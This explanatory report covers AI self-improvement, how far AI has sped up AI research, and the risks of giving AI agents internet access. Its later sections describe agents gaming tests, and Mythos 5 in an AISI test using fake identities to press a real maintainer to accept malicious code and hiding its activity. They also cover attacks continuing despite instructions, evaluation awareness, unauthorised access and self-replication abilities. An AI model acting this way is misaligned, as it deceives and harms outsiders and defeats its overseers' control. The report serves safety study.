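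Ren and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and used SWE-bench Pro as the coding test. The table shows the average percentage scores over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| After the Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| After ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

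This time the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did not carry over to the other two tests. One possible reason is that the 2025 agent started at 14.2 per cent on Polyglot, so almost any sensible repair would have helped it on every test, while an agent that starts at 64 per cent has fewer obvious faults.

### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to its own 27 billion weights and to its graded answers on maths problems. The model could write programs to edit the weights and could test each edit, but the researchers blocked ordinary training. They call this method self-rewriting. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

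That edit changed one setting by the same amount in many layers of the network, and afterwards fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. The model may therefore have improved mainly at finishing its answers. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them.

Each of the eight sessions in this experiment started from the original weights, so they were in effect eight attempts at a single step, not the eight consecutive rounds of improvement that Huxiu reports. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit.

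The model was more impressive at repairing a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten part of one layer with random numbers, and the model found the damage and limited its effect. The model tested its repair only on written maths problems, but the copy's accuracy on images rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model. However, recovering a lost ability is easier to test than gaining a new one, because the researchers know that a solution exists.

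Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, built a system in which each edited model wrote the next edit. In each round the model produced eight candidate edits, and the system kept the one that did best on 500 problems hidden from the model. Accuracy on those problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four rounds and did not change in the fifth.

Picking the best of eight candidates favours those that scored well by chance, so the result on a separate set of 500 problems is more informative. Accuracy on that set rose from 76.3 to 77.75 per cent over the whole chain, or by about seven problems. The experiment covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the edits would help with anything else.

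### Why the gains level off

Most of these loops need an automatic test to determine which changes to keep. Even ELITE needs to check that its code runs. When Ren and colleagues removed those checks, the agent's average score over the three tests fell to 52 per cent, below its starting score of 62.7 per cent. Studies cited in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and can make it worse. This supports Salvaggio's point about checkable tasks.

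A loop that selects by test score tends to find changes that suit the test. In one run, Ren and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of the seven copies in each round instead of combining their ideas. The agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, the test used for selection, reached 91.7 per cent, but its Polyglot score fell to 62 per cent, slightly below its starting score.

Agents can also game a test more directly. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up programs that run on AI chips, then checked whether the programs were still faster when used to train a model. The share of cases in which the agent gamed the test fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, although nobody had selected for honesty. Hiding the scores used for selection may have helped, but the final rate is still high. Sakana AI, which helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports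 similar problems from two years of building such systems. Some changes passed tests but failed in real use, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints.

Better checking takes a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted all the tokens, or units of text, that models processed as agents worked through sequences of tasks. For three methods of self-improvement, checking changes took between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the tokens used for improvement. In one sequence, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck old versions, while the 89 tasks took 182 million.

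The researchers compared these methods with an agent that kept a short note of lessons from its failures. The note-keeping agent was at least as accurate as all three and used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens in total. But the longest sequence had only 89 tasks, so improvements that took many tokens to find had few later tasks in which to make up for them. A company that runs an agent on millions of tasks could afford far more checking. It could also use a faster method, since ELITE finished in about 5 hours while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43.

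The fixed model inside the scaffold also limits how much an agent can improve. ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 85.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 33.3 to 45.6 per cent with Qwen-3.7-Plus, so the improved Qwen agent was still worse than the DeepSeek agent had been at the start. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but it can't supply most of the abilities the model lacks. Editing the model's weights could in principle remove this limit, though the gains from doing so have been small so far.

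The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think AI may face a similar threshold, and that a system needs a good enough description of itself to keep improving. They concede that the mathematics doesn't prove that current models are below this threshold. People have improved AI for decades without fully understanding it, so a complete self-description may not be necessary.

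Some of the levelling off may be due to the tests. An agent that already solves 86.7 per cent of 60 problems can solve at most eight more, however much it improves.

### What would show a loop that compounds

Recursive self-improvement requires the improved systems to also be better at editing code. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because a human-built editor that never improves could produce one.

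Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They had an agent from the middle of their eight-day run rewrite its own code for 50 rounds. The human-built agent then did the same job from the same starting code, and each agent made three attempts. Their average final grades were nearly equal, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but three attempts each are too few to rule out luck. They call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much.

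A convincing test of recursive self-improvement would compare several generations of a system. Researchers would give each generation the same starting code to improve and the same budget, including for checking its changes, then measure progress on tasks that were not used in selection. If each generation improved the code faster than the one before, the gains would be compounding. The acceleration would sustain itself only if that advantage also outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

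No experiment has shown this yet. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved agents seemed to be better editors than the original, but Zhang and Li's chain gained nothing in its fifth round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* concludes that progress on research tasks in existing studies has not led to sustained gains in the ability to do research and improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect practical limits to slow such a loop eventually, but say nobody knows at what point.

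Sakana AI wants agents to write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, using modest amounts of computing power. A fixed model would then no longer limit the agents, but each generation would need its own training run. An ignition test on such a system would therefore be much slower and more expensive than the one Srikanth and colleagues could not afford to repeat.

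## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies, where people still direct the work. Counts of researchers' output, such as lines of code, show much larger gains than measures of how fast the models improve.

### Code and productivity at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

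Claude's reported share of Anthropic's code, more than 80 per cent, is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counts only lines merged into production and its records miss some of Claude's work. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, and a model may use 300 lines where an engineer would have used 100. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had put off for years. The same thing seems to be happening everywhere. GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course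 for 14 billion in a year, but software has not improved nearly as much.

An eightfold rise in code output is still hard to explain if AI speeds up only the writing of code. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of an engineer's job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spent half her week coding in 2024. If coding became instant, she would have twice as much time for planning, reviewing and meetings. But if she produced eight times as much code, each line would get a quarter as much of that time as before. Either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or a lot of the new code matters less than the old.

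In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold estimate in their model from this survey. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

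"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. That speedup would apply to thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding, so an engineer who codes four times faster but still waits a day for a colleague's decision has gained much less. The article calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely.

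### What happened to the controlled trials

A controlled trial compares work done with AI to similar work done without it, so it doesn't depend on people's impressions. METR ran one between February and June 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, around the time Claude Code first appeared, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers.

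METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. And when a developer runs several agents at once, nobody can reliably say how long any one task took. Becker and colleagues thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they could not tell from their data how much.

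Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show how quickly AI improves, because it measures only how quickly people finish tasks. METR's next attempt measured AI improvement directly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

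METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

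The estimate varies widely with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make comparisons with Claude misleading. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

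*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then continued at the old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that this pattern doesn't fit, but that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. If so, AI may still be speeding up the work, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

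METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

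This guess is the hardest part to check because the evidence Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for it. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of material METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

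METR names several ways it could be wrong. The earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. METR could also be underestimating how close full automation is. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but that they had seen "signs of life".

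The result surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR's estimate deserves more weight than estimates usually do when they have such wide error bars and rest mostly on evidence the public can't see, because METR was independent but had access to internal data, and even its pessimistic analyses show some acceleration.

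### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra calculates their speedup in three steps.

Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so doubling the overall pace of progress, the example in Anthropic's policy, requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that this requires a speed-up of about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

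Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, each with an elasticity of about 0.5. Four times as much labour with the same experiments then only doubles the rate of discovery, because the square root of 4 is 2. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up has reached about 10 times, meaning that everything researchers do, including reading and thinking, would have to go ten times faster. A team ten times as large would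 achieve less than that, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the results of the first two steps for three possible speed-ups, assuming that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally to progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up if labour and experiments matter equally | Labour speed-up if labour matters twice as much |
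|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 11 times |

Under METR's range of estimates, AI could therefore be anything from a useful assistant to a technology that has transformed the profession. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only the researchers. But an AI that lets experiments run on fewer chips effectively adds computing power, so the researchers don't need to be sped up as much. Claude has been good at this kind of work in Anthropic's training-code test.

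Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now speed up their work about 12 times. The agreement is striking, but staff reports have the weaknesses already described. Redwood Research doubted that Mythos Preview had produced even a fourfold gain in this sense, so either the autumn's internal models are far more useful or one of Cotra's assumptions is wrong. Her number is less certain than her qualitative point that, when computing power grows no faster than before, research has to speed up by more than overall progress does.

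### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and more investment by the company.

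AI can evidently write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster. One explanation for the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is that Anthropic's internal models were better, or that its staff had reorganised their work around them sooner. The two companies also use different indexes, and Google DeepMind assessed itself while METR assessed Anthropic. A speed-up at the low end of METR's range, such as 1.2 times, would be hard to see in any such index.

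The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work. Both statements could also be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing a large share of the research while only keeping progress from slowing down. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company competing for customers and staff has reasons to sound as if it is accelerating.

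OpenAI's assessment is somewhere in between. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code and number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

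November figures for OpenAI's agents show that they help much more with some research tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

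### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Anyone outside the AI companies can study the models those companies release. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it.

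Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months and the best public models reaching 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

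Models did much worse at some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of METR's own job, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people. The failure at test design matters for AI research because designing a good test is close to deciding which experiment is worth running. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

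The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates for the longest tasks were already uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a 12-hour horizon had doubled every 3.6 months for nine months, it would have reached about 68 hours. METR now reports 27, so horizons on the old and new tasks are clearly not interchangeable.

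A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude models crossed most of this easy range between March 2024 and early 2025, which makes that year's progress look more impressive than it was but doesn't inflate more recent doublings.

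Tasks inside companies are less clearly defined than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of time horizons, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. One projection put the best models at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

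The gap is large, but weakness in the models doesn't explain all of it. The 26.7-hour figure is a projection from benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Some tasks in a real company are impossible or badly explained, and a person would fail at them too. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Even with a figure of 12 minutes, agents can be useful on longer tasks. An agent that fails at half of its two-hour tasks can still save a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

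### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI has very probably sped up AI research at Anthropic, and may have doubled the pace of progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, and nobody has observed what would happen if it stopped growing, so the acceleration hasn't been shown to be self-sustaining.

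The data also cover too short a period to show whether the acceleration is continuing. METR's headline figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. A company could produce that result by speeding up once and then holding a steady pace, or by continuing to speed up. Time horizons don't help much, because their doubling time fell from about seven months to four, and the latest figure of 3.6 months is barely different and comes partly from new tasks.

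Cotra expects the gains to compound, since better models should speed up researchers even more. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details of that analysis. Cotra's third step gives her forecast some support, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI must help more each month just to keep the pace doubled.

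Much of the recent growth in AI's help has come from work with clear answers. The acceleration could end once AI does nearly all of that work, because further gains will then have to come from judgement, where models still do poorly in METR's tests.

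## What internet access adds

Most of the AI research described so far happened on AI companies' own computers. A model working there can already use the code, chips and experimental results without the internet, so internet access adds less to recursive self-improvement than Tegmark's list might suggest. It mainly lets an AI reach people and machines outside the company, to an extent that depends on what the connection permits.

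### Four permissions

Internet access can let an AI read pages, act on websites, talk to people, and obtain money or computing power. A developer can grant each of these permissions separately.

Reading the web helps a little with self-improvement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested searched the research literature, and a coding agent often needs to look up how new software works. But a company can store copies of the papers and software on its own machines, so a live connection is mostly a convenience. Reading the web is more useful for manipulation. A model's training data probably contains nothing about a particular engineer, but a web search might reveal her employer, her colleagues and her recent complaints.

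An agent that can act on websites can fill in forms, open accounts, post text and submit code. This access adds little to AI companies' research, which they do on internal systems. It can help with manipulation, because the agent can plant false evidence or impersonate people. It also makes possible harms that involve neither self-improvement nor manipulation, such as breaking into a stranger's computer.

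Talking to people matters most for manipulation. An ordinary chatbot talks only to people who open it, whereas an agent with an email account can choose whom to contact and write under several names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test can't show how real people would respond.

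Money and computing power could matter for self-improvement, since a shortage of chips for experiments is one of its main limits. But AI companies, where models already work, have far more chips than an agent could easily rent unnoticed. An escaped AI would need money to keep running. If a server that can run one copy costs $20 an hour, the AI would have to earn about $14,400 a month, and twice that to run a second copy. With enough income it could keep spreading, but training a better successor would cost vastly more.

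The claim that internet access matters less for self-improvement is mostly true of AI inside companies. AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened Gemini's training on Google's own computers. Access still helps indirectly, because customers pay for agents that can use the web and companies spend the revenue on chips. The claim is false for an AI outside a company, which would depend on the internet for everything it needed to improve itself.

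### How the permission widened

In 2021, OpenAI gave a version of GPT-3 a simple text browser and trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*). The model could take up to 100 actions per question. It could search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and save quotations, but it couldn't fill in forms.

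The WebGPT paper suggests that if the model had been able to edit web pages, it might have changed Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. No human demonstrator did this, but the researchers thought reinforcement learning would probably have encouraged it if the model had discovered the tactic. They considered the actual risk very low, because WebGPT could only search and follow links and was far from capable enough to get around that limit. They wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training.

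Even though WebGPT only read the web, its training created an incentive that could lead to manipulation. People judged its answers partly by the references it supplied, so training rewarded it for choosing sources they would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this and expected the problem to be worse in more capable models.

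In March 2023, a month before Tegmark's interview, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. The browsing plugin could still only fetch pages, but other companies' plugins let ChatGPT use their services, for example to search for flights or assemble a grocery order. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click and type on ordinary websites. The personal agents of late 2026 send email and make purchases through accounts that their users connect. These agents can do much of what WebGPT's designers had ruled out, and they are far more capable than WebGPT was.

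### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave capable agents open internet access in tests described in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. The agents' task was to attack a simulated computer network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them access so that they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber-attacks.

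AISI made 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The model also sent messages and files directly to people, and one agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

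AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The incident is good evidence that a model may deceive people without being asked to, in order to finish a task, but weaker evidence that models seek power in general. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI thinks they were trying to complete the challenge. AISI also accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or leave people alone, and mistakes in some runs led the agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they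 needed.

AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nakano and colleagues had warned about something similar.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the run with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of the work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

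With about four such additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues think this was motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated.

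Eight models also attempted 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which attacking an outsider was one way to make progress. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
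| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further, as the later OpenAI models did. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. It might behave differently on the real internet.

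Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5, but they also became better at recognising tests. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment, and newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

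Anthropic's own audits also show growing evaluation awareness. In 32 per cent of audit conversations with Opus 5 and 43 per cent with Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that compares these figures, criticises Anthropic for not saying how much the models' behaviour changes as a result. A developer would need to know this before giving such a model more access.

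### Anthropic's response and access by mistake

In its first public statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. It later judged Mythos 5 more harshly, calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations.

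Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Several of those incidents happened in tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records but missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

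These cases weaken the old assurance that developers would keep a powerful AI offline. Anthropic meant to do so but failed without noticing, in one case for months. The models' behaviour is less damning than in AISI's test, because the models had good reason to think the systems they attacked were simulated.

### Copying itself and paying its way

The argument for keeping AI offline depends on whether an escaped AI could keep itself running, as well as on its access to websites. AISI introduced RepliBench in April 2025 to measure the abilities this would take. The test covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of storage, setting up the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there.

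The best of the first five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well at many of the separate parts. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build a lasting set-up. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

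AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, gave a success rate of about 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. Those scores are a year old, and models can now work alone for much longer, so the current figure is probably higher. Even a model with a high average score may be unable to do the whole job, because one step it can't manage may be enough to stop it. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 41 per cent of the time. Test environments also have no cloud providers looking for stolen models or suspicious payments.

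A model with published weights would not need to steal them, because anyone can download them. AISI found that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model can run itself and pay its own costs this year, an open model may be able to do so soon afterwards, and no company could then withdraw its access by changing a setting.

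### Whether keeping a model offline would help

An offline model can still act through its users, which is one objection to withholding access. If it writes a program and someone runs it, the program can do anything that person's computer can. But the user then has to take each step, which is slower and gives somebody a chance to notice a problem. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code provided a similar check, as the recipient rather than the user. Such checks get weaker as people rely more on AI. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT's citations would make its answers look more authoritative than they deserved.

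Training text has already given models much of the general knowledge they could find online, which is another argument against restricting their access. But that text doesn't cover what happened this morning, or much about most private individuals. The argument also doesn't count against restricting access to prevent models from acting online. Mythos 5 could presumably have described a fake identity without a connection, but it needed one to use that identity on a real person.

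Search also makes answers more accurate. On a test built around common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75 per cent of the time, and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, although it did worse than people and sometimes quoted unreliable sources. In 56 per cent of comparisons between longer answers, judges preferred WebGPT's to those written by the people who had shown it how to use the browser. Without search, an AI that people consult about medicine or the law would be worse, and perhaps more dangerous.

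WebGPT became more accurate with permission only to search and read, so that gain is no reason to let a model send email or open accounts. Reading isn't completely safe, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant for any AI that reads it. But an agent that follows such instructions can do much less damage if it can only read.

### Taking access away

Internet access is easier to withdraw than a skill because a developer can cut it off without retraining the model. When AISI ended its runs in July, the models kept their hacking ability but could no longer use it on anyone outside.

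The replays suggest that developers should enforce such limits in software instead of relying on instructions, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after reading instructions not to. AISI has drawn a similar lesson and now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

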